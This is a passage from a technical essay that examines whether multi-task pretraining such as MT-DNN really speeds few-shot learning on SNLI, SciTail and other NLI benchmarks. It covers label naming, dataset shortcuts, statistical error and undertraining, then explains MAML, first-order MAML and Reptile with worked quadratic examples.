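| MultiNLI | SICK | BERT-base | 55.0 | 57 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis |
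| SNLI | SICK | BERT-base | 56.4 | 57 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | SciTail | BERT-base | 49.8 | 60 | Li and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | SciTail | MT-DNN | 50.3 | 60 | Li and colleagues |
| SNLI | SciTail | BERT-base | 64.2 | 63 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DocNLI | SciTail | RoBERTa-large | 78.2 | 60 | *DocNLI* |

The SciTail scores range from 50 to 78 percent, so the subtraction used for SNLI does not work here. MT-DNN's 81.9 percent after 23 pairs could be a gain of over 30 points or just a few. One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the low scores are a poor measure of how well these models can distinguish the labels. A random forest, a much simpler classifier, scored 70.2 percent on SciTail after training on SNLI, using 19 measures of how similar the two sentences are in wording and length. BERT scored 64.2 percent, although it has access to the same words and far more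 information. A plausible explanation is that BERT's features contain the relevant information but its head puts the boundary between the labels in the wrong place for SciTail.

Twenty-three examples can fix that by showing which side of the line is "entails" and roughly where the line should go. But a sample with about eight "entails" pairs can hardly teach a network to reason about plant stems and xylem. The case against the first premise is therefore less direct on SciTail than on SNLI, but the premise still looks unlikely.

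### RTE and CoLA

If overlap between the source and target tasks produces the gains, tasks closely related to one of the sources should gain more than tasks that are not. MT-DNN's results on GLUE allow a rough test of this. RTE is an inference dataset, like MultiNLI. CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and no other GLUE task resembles it. With the larger BERT, multi-task training raised the development score on RTE from 71.1 to 83.4 percent. The score on CoLA, which is a correlation scaled to 100 rather than accuracy, rose from 61.8 to 63.5.

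The two tasks also differ in size: RTE has about 2,500 training examples and CoLA 8,500, so RTE might have gained more simply because it has less data of its own. Pilault and colleagues provide a little evidence on this by listing results for STILTs, another method, which trains BERT on an intermediate labelled task and then on the target task. STILTs raised RTE from 70.0 to 83.4, the same score as MT-DNN's, but did not change the scores on CoLA (62.1) or MRPC (92.3), a paraphrase dataset with 3,700 examples. So a small training set does not guarantee a gain, and neither does having a related task available, since the Quora question pairs are also a paraphrase dataset. However, MRPC's score of 92.3 leaves less room to improve.

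A zero-label result is stronger evidence for overlap on RTE. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-base on SNLI, with no RTE training, and it scored 70.8 percent on RTE pairs. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-base on RTE's own 2,500 training examples, and it scored 66.4 percent on the test set. The test pairs differ, and Zhang and colleagues used labelled pairs from all 14 datasets to decide when to stop training, so a few RTE labels had some influence. Even so, SNLI seems to have prepared BERT for RTE about as well as RTE's own training set did.

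### Shortcuts that transfer

A high zero-label accuracy does not prove that a model can do inference. Crowd workers have habits when they write hypotheses that leave clues to the label, such as often using "no" and "never" in contradictions. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it scored 66.9 percent. Always giving one label scores 32.8 percent.

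Some of these clues also work on MultiNLI, where the same classifier scored 43.7 percent on the matched genres, 12 points better than always giving one label. This is expected, since the two datasets were made by nearly the same procedure. Across the 14 datasets, the classifier averaged 45.8 percent, slightly worse than always giving the most common label. The shortcuts therefore carry over between the two datasets that matter most for MT-DNN, but hardly at all to the average dataset.

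Shortcuts shared by the two datasets probably account for some of the 80.4 percent accuracy from MultiNLI to SNLI. It is unclear how much, because Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier only from SNLI to MultiNLI. The classifier scored 12 points above the baseline, far less than BERT's 46, so shortcuts in the hypotheses are unlikely to explain most of BERT's gain.

Shortcuts also affect the rest of the learning curve. As a model trains on more SNLI pairs, it can learn clues that exist only in SNLI, which raise its score on SNLI's own test set. Zhang and colleagues tested DRiFt, a method that focuses training on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It lowered an LSTM's accuracy on SNLI from 79.6 to 71.3 percent but raised its average on the other datasets from 49.4 to 52.7 percent. So at least some of what a model learns from SNLI labels is specific to that dataset rather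 than about inference in general.

### Reusing features or learning new ones

The same dispute arose over MAML, a meta-learning method that also aims at fast adaptation. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* whether the gradient steps on a new task change how the network represents its input, or whether the representation is already good enough and only the head has to adjust.

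One study used a network with four layers and a head on MiniImageNet, a benchmark in which each task is to tell five classes of photographs apart after one or five labelled examples of each. After ordinary MAML training, the researchers froze the four layers so only the head could adapt to a new task. Accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.3 percent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 percent with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5.

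Raghu and colleagues explain that the head has to change because its outputs stand for different classes in each task. The five outputs might stand for dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone in one task, and for airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin in the next. This is the naming problem again, with 120 possible assignments instead of six. They also found that they could remove the head after training. The model can then give a new image the label of the labelled images with the most similar features, without any gradient steps.

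These were small image networks, and the tasks in MiniImageNet are all much alike. Reuse may work less well when the new task is less like the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points to BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the layers below the head and keeps the head fixed. BOIL beat both MAML and the head-only version when the test tasks came from a different dataset than the training tasks, so reuse isn't always the best way to do few-shot learning. Still, a method described as "fast adaptation" can do well on few-shot benchmarks while changing almost nothing except the head.

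In 2019, Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith used similar reasoning to build a diagnostic called inoculation by fine-tuning. It tests models that do well on a standard dataset but badly on a "challenge" dataset designed to be difficult for them. The researcher fine-tunes the model on a small number of challenge examples. If accuracy then jumps on the challenge set and holds up on the original data, the likely explanation is that the original training data lacked examples of that kind but the model already had the ability, so it learned little that was new from fine-tuning. If accuracy on the challenge set stays low, the problem is probably in the model itself.

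Recent work calls fine-tuning elicitation if the model already had the ability in some form, and teaching if it did not. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring the difference with excess description length, which is based on the online code length that Yogatama and colleagues used. The excess is the number of bits needed to send the labels while the model is still learning, minus the number the finished model would need for the same labels.

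The model with three nameless groups needs log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for the first label and one more bit for the first label from a second group, because two names are left. It needs no bits for the other labels, and the finished model needs none for any label. The excess is therefore 2.58 bits, or log₂ 6, whether the dataset has a hundred pairs or half a million. Accuracy rises by 67 points with less than three bits of information. A model that had to learn to tell the groups apart would need extra bits for many more labels along the way. In practice, this only works if the blocks of labels are small. With a first block of 10,000 labels, as in the SQuAD experiment, the bits needed for naming and for real learning would largely be combined in the same block.

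### What reuse does and does not support

One reply is that transfer is meant to reuse what a model learned from its source tasks. If MultiNLI already contains most of what SNLI requires, a model that exploits this has done what it should.

The practical claim is right. Someone with 549 SNLI labels and no budget for more should start from MT-DNN, which saves about 15,500 labels whatever the cause. But this doesn't show that multi-task training makes a model quicker to learn new tasks. If it did, the saving would carry over to a target task unrelated to any of the source tasks, and the results on SICK and CoLA suggest that it would mostly vanish. For anyone deciding whether to use a multi-task start, the similarity between the source tasks and the target is a better guide than the 30 points on SNLI.

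Three controls would settle most of this. The simplest is to report zero-label accuracy alongside the learning curve, since this requires no extra training. The model should keep the head from its closest source task, and the paper should report how it matched the source labels to the target labels. If the head is new, the raw score means little, as the 24.2 percent on SciTail shows. In that case, the paper should try every assignment of label names to outputs and report the best score. With three labels, that means computing six scores from one set of predictions.

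Another control is to remove the sister task from training. For SNLI, this would mean training MT-DNN on GLUE without MultiNLI, and preferably without RTE. Liang and colleagues ran the converse experiment when they trained on MultiNLI alone and lost no accuracy on SNLI. Li and colleagues may have accidentally run something close to the missing experiment. They also trained an MT-DNN on small SNLI samples, without saying which source tasks it had used. It scored 47.5 percent with 300 pairs and 77.3 with 3,000, against 47.4 and 78.7 for plain BERT. Their MultiNLI-trained MT-DNN scored 78.5 with no SNLI pairs. Either the first model had no MultiNLI training, in which case the other source tasks gave almost no benefit at these sample sizes, or its fine-tuning was too short to make use of the MultiNLI training.

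The last control is to shuffle the label names, for instance by swapping "entails" and "contradicts" throughout the target data. This is uninformative with a new random head, which has not yet learned any label names, so the accuracy curve should look the same on average. With a head kept from MultiNLI, accuracy should fall from about 80 percent to roughly 30, because the head's label names are still right only for the neutral pairs. If accuracy then returns to about 80 percent within a few dozen examples, the model is using the target labels mostly to learn which name goes with which class. A slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because a confident head can take many gradient steps to reverse even when the features beneath it need no change.

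## Chance, tuning and undertrained baselines at small sample sizes

The second premise is that BERT and MT-DNN were compared fairly and that the difference between them exceeds chance variation. BERT's 52.5 percent on SNLI depends partly on chance, through which 549 pairs the researchers drew, the random seed of each run and the items in the development set. It also depends on settings the researchers chose, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and a poor choice can lower one model's accuracy more than the other's.

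### Error from a finite development set

A score on a development set is only an estimate, because a different set of sentence pairs would have given a slightly different score. For a model with true accuracy p, tested on m items, the typical size of the error is the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p) / m)

At 91 percent accuracy, this is 0.8 points on SciTail's 1,304 development pairs and 0.3 points on SNLI's 9,800 or so. If two models have independent errors, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For the MT-DNN curves, this gives:

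| | SNLI 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | SciTail 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (points) | 29.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 30.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gap in standard errors | 47 | 13 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 18 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Two equally good models could easily differ by up to about two standard errors. MT-DNN's 0.6-point lead with 10 percent of SciTail is well within that range, and so are its leads on both development sets with all the training data. Its leads with 0.1 percent of the data are far too large for the choice of development items to explain. Averaging over five runs doesn't remove the error from that choice, because every run uses the same items.

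These standard errors are probably too large, because both models answered the same questions. If a development set happens to contain many easy pairs, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. The difference depends only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If MT-DNN alone is right on b items and BERT alone is right on c, MT-DNN's lead is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/m.

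With 10 percent of the SciTail training data, MT-DNN's lead, b − c, is about 8 items. If only one of the two models is right on 65 items, or 5 percent of the evaluation set, the standard error is 0.6 points, as large as the lead itself. The lead would reach two standard errors only with 16 or fewer such items, for example 12 in MT-DNN's favour and 4 in BERT's. Liu and colleagues report only the accuracies, so readers can't calculate the standard error from the paper.

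### Error from the draw and the seed

Liu and colleagues report only the mean of their five draws at each size. BERT's mean of 52.5 percent on SNLI could come from five runs that all scored about 52, or from two failed runs at 33 percent, which is chance, and three runs at 65. In the second case, BERT would learn the task from 549 pairs in some runs and fail in others.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the effect of the seed by fine-tuning the larger BERT 2,100 times, changing only the random starting values of the output head and the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of 25 sets of starting values and 25 orders on each of three small GLUE datasets, and 15 of each on SST, a set of film reviews with 67,000 training examples. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on RTE, one of the small datasets,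 and 0.3 points on SST. The starting values and the order contributed about equally to the variation. Some runs on the small datasets did no better than always giving the most common label.

The best RTE run scored 77.3 percent, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. A paper that compares the best of many runs of its own method with a single baseline run could therefore report a gain of several points even if its method is no better than the baseline.

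Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, separated more of these sources of variation. They fine-tuned BERT-base and a similar model on seven classification datasets, with 1,000 labelled examples each. They varied one factor at a time and repeated this under 100 random combinations of the others. Their importance score is the variation due to one factor minus the variation due to all the others, as a share of the total. It averaged 0.52 for the split into training and test data and 0.34 for the choice of which examples to label. On the two-class datasets, the order of examples scored 0.25 and the initial weights 0.19. Five seeds on one fixed sample would therefore miss much of the variation. Drawing a new sample for each run, as Liu and colleagues did, is the better design, although they drew only five.

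In *Learning to Few-Shot Learn Across Diverse Natural Language Classification Tasks*, Bansal, Jha and McCallum (2019) come closest to repeating the SciTail experiment. They built a multi-task BERT that they describe as comparable to MT-DNN, although its source tasks also included SNLI. They drew ten random samples of each size and reported the standard deviations.

| SciTail training pairs | 8 | 16 | 32 |
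|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all weights trained | 58.5 ± 9.7 | 57.9 ± 10.7 | 65.7 ± 6.8 |
| Multi-task BERT, all weights trained | 64.0 ± 14.4 | 68.2 ± 10.3 | 75.4 ± 4.8 |
| Multi-task BERT, only the head trained | 74.4 ± 5.9 | 79.1 ± 3.1 | 79.6 ± 2.3 |

If both starting points have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between their means over five draws has a standard error of √(10²/5 + 10²/5), or 6.3 points. A 30-point gap is nearly five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6.1-point gap with 235 SciTail pairs is more likely to be. The spread is probably smaller at that size, but even a standard deviation of 5 points would put the gap within two standard errors of zero.

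The gaps in this table are also well below 30 points. With 16 or 32 pairs, multi-task BERT leads by about 10 points when all its weights are trained. When only the head is trained, it leads by 21 points with 16 pairs and 14 points with 32. Class balance may account for part of the difference from the MT-DNN result, because Bansal and colleagues used SciTail's test set, where chance is 60 percent instead of 50.

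With 16 pairs, training only the head instead of the whole network raised multi-task BERT's accuracy by 11 points, about as much as switching from plain BERT to multi-task BERT did when all weights were trained. Comparing the two models under identical settings may therefore be unfair, since the best settings for one may suit the other badly.

### Ninety updates, or five

The MT-DNN paper reports batches of 32 and at most five passes over the training data. If these settings also applied to the small samples, the 23 SciTail pairs fit in a single batch and fine-tuning took at most five updates. The 549 SNLI pairs made 18 batches, or at most 90 updates, compared with about 86,000 for the full SNLI training set. Using a smaller sample therefore cuts the number of labels and the amount of training by roughly the same factor, and the learning curve alone can't show which of the two lowers the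 accuracy.

Five updates can change each weight only slightly. Adamax, the optimiser that Liu and colleagues used, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so five updates at a learning rate of 0.00005 move a weight by at most roughly 0.00025. The random initial weights in a new BERT head are typically around 0.02, or 80 times larger. Small coordinated changes to 110 million weights can still have a large effect, and MT-DNN did reach 81.9 percent, presumably under the same settings. But someone with only 23 labels would have no reason to stop after five updates, because more passes need no more labels and take almost no time with so little data.

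Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested the two effects separately. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the larger BERT on 1,000 SciTail pairs with 25 random seeds. Three passes through these pairs gave a mean accuracy of 69.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 17.9. Using 71 passes, about as many updates as three passes through the full training set, raised the mean to 87.5 percent and cut the standard deviation to 0.9. The best single run hardly changed (89.4 percent with three passes and 89.1 percent with 71), so the extra training mainly prevented failed runs.

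Training on all of SciTail gave 95.1 percent accuracy. Cutting the data to 1,000 pairs seemed to lower accuracy by 25 points when both runs made three passes over their data, but the drop was less than 8 points when both runs had the same number of updates.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, found a similar effect on MultiNLI. With 1,000 training pairs and 20 seeds, the larger BERT scored 52.2 percent after three passes and 67.5 after longer training. Resetting the layers nearest the output (up to six of 24) to random values before fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66.4 percent with three passes and 68.8 with longer training. Resetting layers gives the model no new information about the task, so the 14-point gain with three passes suggests that the usual procedure was training it badly. They think the top layers are too specialised in the pretraining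 task and slow down learning.

Another fault was in the optimiser. Adam, the method most often used with BERT, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which a standard correction compensates for. The original BERT code left that correction out. With the usual constants, this multiplies the size of update t by

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

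or 3.2 at the first update, 6.5 at the tenth, 3.4 at the ninetieth and 1.3 at the thousandth. A long run soon leaves the problem behind, but a run of 90 updates takes steps several times too large from beginning to end. On RTE, 48 percent of the 50 runs without the correction scored below 55 percent, close to guessing. On the full MultiNLI training set, the correction made no difference. The fault therefore depresses only the left end of a learning curve.

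Zhang, Wu and colleagues list the MT-DNN software among the projects that adopted the uncorrected optimiser. The 2019 paper names Adamax as its optimiser, so the missing correction may not have affected its curves. The curves also came from BERT-base, a smaller model with which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability. Too few updates could still have kept the model's accuracy down without making any run fail dramatically.

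### How much longer training might recover

None of these studies reran the MT-DNN comparison, so the effect of longer training on the 30-point gap can only be inferred. BERT scored 52.5 percent on SNLI after at most 90 updates on 549 pairs, and the larger BERT scored 52.2 percent on MultiNLI after 96 updates on 1,000 pairs. Longer training then added 15 points on MultiNLI. If it did the same on SNLI, about half of the gap would disappear. But the MultiNLI gain is one result from a larger model on a harder dataset with nearly twice as many examples, so the true figure could be well above or below half.

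The evidence on SciTail points against undertraining. Bansal and colleagues tuned their settings partly on SciTail, and plain BERT still scored no better than chance with 16 pairs. BERT also does well on larger samples in the MT-DNN paper. A straight line between its scores at 235 and 2,359 pairs, on the logarithmic axis, gives 87.4 percent at 1,000 pairs, almost exactly what Mosbach and colleagues got from the larger BERT with 71 passes. Any undertraining of BERT on SciTail seems to have been confined to the very smallest samples.

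Some of the advantage from source tasks also remains when the baseline is trained properly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT on RTE with the corrected optimiser and got 69.5 percent. Longer training raised this to 72.3 percent, while training on MultiNLI before RTE raised it to 81.8 percent. Undertraining can't plausibly explain that 12-point gain over 69.5 percent. The gains on their other three datasets were one point or less.

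Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) make a more recent comparison on SNLI in *FLEX*. Their model, UniFew, treats every task as a multiple-choice question, and in this test they always gave it 600 updates, regardless of the number of examples. Without training on their source tasks, it scored 54.4 percent with no SNLI labels and 75.6 percent with 16 training examples per class. After training on source tasks that included MultiNLI, it scored 83.8 and 84.9 percent. Forty-eight training pairs, plus another 48 for deciding when to stop, reduced the gap from 29 points to 9. UniFew is larger than BERT-base and had already trained on labelled question-answering data, so it is not strictly a plain start. Still, a model without inference training clearly need not be 30 points behind after 549 pairs.

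The second premise holds in part. Chance can't account for the lead at 0.1 percent, and a multi-task start very probably has an advantage there. The size of that advantage is much less certain, especially on SNLI, so the data multiplier of 29 is uncertain too.

### Labels spent on choosing settings

Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose the number of training updates for each small dataset by comparing scores on validation data. In the MultiNLI experiment, they used 1,000 labelled pairs for validation in addition to the 1,000 for training. Someone with only 1,000 labelled pairs couldn't have trained on all of them and still had separate pairs for validation.

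*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes tuned few-shot learning, in which the model trains on a few examples but the researcher uses many more to decide how to train it, from true few-shot learning, in which the few examples have to serve both purposes. The paper tests the difference on ADAPET, a method that had led the field with 32 training examples per task. It compares ways of choosing among 16 combinations of two settings. The best combinations, picked with the full validation sets, averaged 77.2 percent over eight tasks. A random choice averaged 73.9, slightly better than the 73.0 from cross-validation, in which the 32 examples take turns as training and validation data. At 73.0, ADAPET falls behind two older methods it had appeared to beat.

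Choosing settings with only 32 examples is hard because, at 75 percent accuracy, a score has a standard error of 7.7 points, while the settings differ by only a few points. A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggests that several thousand examples are needed to choose settings that are better than average. They found a similar problem with prompts for GPT-3 and smaller models, where prompts chosen with five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones.

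We cannot tell whether this affects the MT-DNN curves, because Liu and colleagues do not explain how they decided when to stop training. If they kept the model from the training pass that scored best on the development set, the result for 23 SciTail pairs also depended on that set's 1,304 labels. By the same straight-line estimate as before, plain BERT trained on all 1,327 pairs would score about 88 percent, above MT-DNN's 81.9.

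### Better designs for small samples

Researchers can avoid hidden labels by choosing the settings on other tasks. The FLEX benchmark of Bragg and colleagues provides no validation data for its target tasks, so researchers have to fix their settings on separate datasets beforehand. Each test, called an episode, has its own training set of one to five examples per class, and the classes need not be balanced.

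In the FLEX paper's simulations, where the true accuracies were known, a benchmark needed more than 60 episodes before its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. Several earlier benchmarks had used one, five or ten. FLEX uses 90 episodes per dataset, with about 470 test items per episode, because this gave good precision in a manageable 48 hours of GPU time. Every method gets the same episodes, which allows paired comparisons.

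The benchmark *CLUES* (2021) uses five series of nested training sets for each task, so that within a series the set of 20 examples contains the set of 10, and the set of 30 contains both. Each larger set adds examples without replacing the old ones, which removes some noise from the slope of the learning curve. *FewNLU* (2021), another benchmark, focuses on how to split a small set of labels between training and choosing settings, and re-evaluates earlier methods under a common procedure.

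These precautions are still needed with larger models. Pecher and colleagues also studied models of up to 13 billion weights, given examples in the prompt. The choice of examples was usually the most important source of variation. But for one model with 7 billion weights, the importance of this choice on film reviews fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a related problem in pretraining when they examined how loss falls as models grow from 4 million to 268 million weights. When they tried only 4 or 16 settings at each size, they couldn't see a reliable trend, but with 256 settings the trend was accurate enough to predict the larger models. The smallest models were the most sensitive to the choice of settings. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million weights,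 compared with 28 percent at 134 million. The experiments varied model size and the amount of raw text, not the number of labels, but they show how equal tuning at every point can distort a curve if one end needs more tuning than the other.

A sound report of a learning curve would therefore include:

- the number of target examples and the number of updates at each point, along with a check that more updates do not raise the score of the weaker starting point;
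- all the labels used, including those for choosing settings, with separate tuning for each starting point on the same budget;
- the result of every run, including failed ones, instead of only the mean;
- enough random draws for the size of gap in question (with a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes 50 draws per starting point to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2 points);
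- the same draws and test items for both starting points, with each model's answers published so that others can make paired comparisons.

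## How meta-learning trains a starting point

MT-DNN trained on several hundred thousand labels that plain BERT never had, so we can't tell from its lead whether the training method made any difference, which is the third premise. Testing that premise requires two starting points trained on the same source tasks by different methods. One method is joint training. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known alternative, MAML.

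Joint training lowers the loss of the weights as they stand. But anyone who uses those weights as a starting point will fine-tune them first, so the loss after fine-tuning is the one that matters. MAML trains for that loss directly, through a long series of short fine-tuning exercises on the source tasks:

1. Sample a source task, and draw two separate sets of examples from it, a support set and a query set.
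2. Copy the current weights.
3. Take k gradient steps on the copy, using the support set.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the query set.
5. Throw the copy away, and change the original weights so that the same k steps would have ended with a lower loss.

Adapting the copy is called the inner loop, and changing the original weights is called the outer loop. Like a test set, the query set has to be separate, because otherwise a starting point could score well just by memorising the support examples quickly.

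### MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile

Let θ be the starting weights, Lᵢ the loss on source task i, and α the size of an inner step. The inner loop begins at θᵢ⁽⁰⁾ = θ and repeats

θᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = θᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − α ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

k times on the support set. Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. MAML then updates the start by

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇_θ Lᵢ(θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where β is the size of an outer step, the sum runs over the sampled tasks, and the loss comes from the query set.

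The small θ under the gradient sign makes this expensive. It means the slope with respect to the starting weights, although the loss depends on the adapted ones. Take a model with one weight and one inner step, so that θ′ = θ − αL′(θ). If θ moves by a small amount δ, then θ′ moves by (1 − αL″(θ))δ, because the slope that determines the inner step has changed too. L″, the slope of the slope, is a second derivative. With many weights and k steps, the chain rule gives one such factor per step:

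∇_θ Lᵢ(θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) = (I − αHᵢ⁽⁰⁾)(I − αHᵢ⁽¹⁾) ⋯ (I − αHᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) gᵢ

where gᵢ is the ordinary gradient at the adapted weights, I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, at inner step j. For BERT-base, a Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Software never writes it out, because the update needs only its product with a vector, but even that takes extra passes through the network.

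First-order MAML leaves out all the brackets and uses gᵢ alone:

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ gᵢ

First-order MAML computes the gradient at the weights a copy of the model reaches after training on a task, then applies that gradient to the original weights, as if moving the starting point by δ would move the end point by exactly δ.

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed an even simpler rule called Reptile. It needs no query set and no gradient at the end point, and just moves the start part of the way towards the adapted copies:

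θ ← θ + ε (1/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − θ)

where n is the number of sampled tasks and ε is the fraction of the distance to move.

With k = 1, Reptile is ordinary joint training. A single inner step gives θᵢ⁽¹⁾ − θ = −α∇Lᵢ(θ), and putting this into the rule gives

θ ← θ − εα (1/n) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

which is a gradient step on the average loss of the source tasks, with learning rate εα. From k = 2 on, the later inner gradients come from weights that have already moved towards one task, so their sum is no longer the joint gradient.

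To see what the later steps add, Nichol and colleagues expanded all three updates for small α. On average, each update combines the joint-training direction with a second direction. The second leads to model weights at which gradients from different batches of the same task agree more, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the others. If k now counts all the batches drawn from a task, including any query batch, the weight of the second direction relative to the first is 2(k − 1)α in MAML, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and (k − 1)α/2 in Reptile. MAML therefore gives the second direction four times as much relative weight as Reptile does. The expansion holds only if αk is small.

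In *Investigating Meta-Learning Algorithms for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Dou, Yu and Anastasopoulos (2019) applied all three rules to BERT on GLUE datasets. They sampled eight tasks for each outer update and took five inner steps of size 0.001 on each task, so each change to the starting weights required 40 inner gradients. In their main runs, they sampled larger datasets more often, as MT-DNN does, so the sampling scheme does not confound a comparison with MT-DNN.

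### Two tasks worked by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each task has the loss

(a/2)(w − c)²

where c is the best value of w for that task and a measures how steep the loss is. A shallow task has a = 1 and c = 0, and a steep task has a = 9 and c = 1.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of each is a(w − c), so the sum is lowest where w + 9(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.9. This is close to the steep task's optimum of w = 1, because the same distance from the optimum adds nine times as much loss on that task.

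Now allow one inner step of size 0.1. The distance to a task's optimum shrinks by a fixed factor:

w′ − c = (1 − 0.1a)(w − c)

The factor is 0.9 for the shallow task and 0.1 for the steep one. One step hardly helps with the shallow task but removes nine-tenths of the distance on the steep task, wherever w started. The summed loss after the step is

½ × 0.9² × w² + (9/2) × 0.1² × (w − 1)² = 0.405w² + 0.045(w − 1)²

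which is lowest at w = 0.1. MAML settles next to the shallow task's optimum, because the inner step will take care of the steep task anyway.

Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, prove that on quadratic losses like these, each method amounts to ordinary training on a reweighted loss. Joint training gives a task the weight a. First-order MAML gives it a(1 − αa)ᵏ, and MAML a(1 − αa)²ᵏ. With one inner step, this gives:

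| Method | Weight on shallow task | Weight on steep task | Settles at w | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with k = 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| First-order MAML | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| MAML | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

With one inner step, first-order MAML settles at 0.5, exactly halfway between the two tasks' optima. With two, it would reach 0.1, the same point MAML reaches with one. Reptile's starting point moves further from the joint-training solution as the number of inner steps, k, grows. It settles at about 0.71 with five steps and approaches 0.5 with very many, because each copy then ends up at its own task's optimum and the start moves to the midpoint between them.

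If the two tasks were equally steep, the factor 1 − αa would be the same for both and would cancel, so every method would settle at the same w. The objectives in this example disagree only because the tasks learn at different speeds. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, extend this to linear regression with many tasks, half of them slow and half fast. MAML gains most if the slow tasks have similar optima that lie far from those of the fast tasks. With enough examples per task, the excess loss after one step is larger from the joint start by a factor of about

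1 + R²/r

where R is the distance between the centres of the slow and fast optima, scaled for the number of weights, and r is the variance of the slow optima. If the slow tasks are widely scattered, no single start is close to all of them, and MAML has little to offer.

These speeds depend on the optimiser as well as the task. Collins and colleagues point out that rescaling the data would make their two example tasks equally hard. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which may reduce some of the differences in speed in practice, so the example probably overstates what MAML could gain on BERT.

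### Longer adaptation

The MAML start is only better for someone who is going to adapt it. The same formulas give the summed loss after any number of steps:

| Steps taken on each task | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the joint start (w = 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Loss from the MAML start (w = 0.1) | 3.65 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.0000001 |

Before any adaptation step, the MAML start is eight times worse. Zero-label accuracy could therefore understate the value of a meta-learned start, since a method that improves accuracy after adaptation may reduce it beforehand. Tian and Gorinski (2020), in *Improving End-to-End Speech-to-Intent Classification with Reptile*, think Reptile differs here. It repeatedly moves the weights towards weights trained on the task, so it should still produce a usable model without adaptation. They also apply it to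 a single task, with no source tasks.

After one step, the loss from the MAML start is 0.29 lower than from the other start, and after 50 steps the difference is almost zero. The MAML loss is still 81 times smaller at that point, but both losses are too small to matter. A long enough run reaches each task's optimum from either start, so a better start can greatly reduce the training needed without changing the end result.

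### Gradient steps are not examples

The horizontal axis of that table shows the number of gradient steps, whereas a learning curve's shows the number of labelled examples. Finn and colleagues set these two numbers separately. Their "K-shot" task with N classes provides NK labelled examples, and the model can take one or many gradient steps on them. Nichol and colleagues illustrate MAML and Reptile with a network that takes 32 gradient steps to fit 10 points of a sine wave.

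The difference between needing fewer updates and needing fewer labeled examples matters for the MT-DNN curves, because training on 23 SciTail pairs may have allowed only five updates. A starting point that needs fewer updates would do well there even if it didn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed.

The number of examples also matters, even when the number of steps is fixed, because a gradient from a few examples is noisy. The two losses above arise when each task is to predict y = cx with one weight and the inputs x are normally distributed with mean zero and variance a. If each inner step uses m random examples, Collins and colleagues' result implies that the weight MAML gives a task increases by 2α²a³/m, which is 14.6/m for the steep task and only 0.02/m for the shallow one. MAML then settles at 0.23 with 100 examples and 0.66 with 10, instead of 0.1. One noisy step no longer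 reliably solves the steep task, so the start has to be closer to it. After a step on 10 examples, the loss is 0.34 from the joint start and 0.27 from the MAML start, so MAML's eightfold advantage has almost gone. In this example, meta-learning helps most when steps are few and examples plentiful, but its users usually have in mind cases with few labels.

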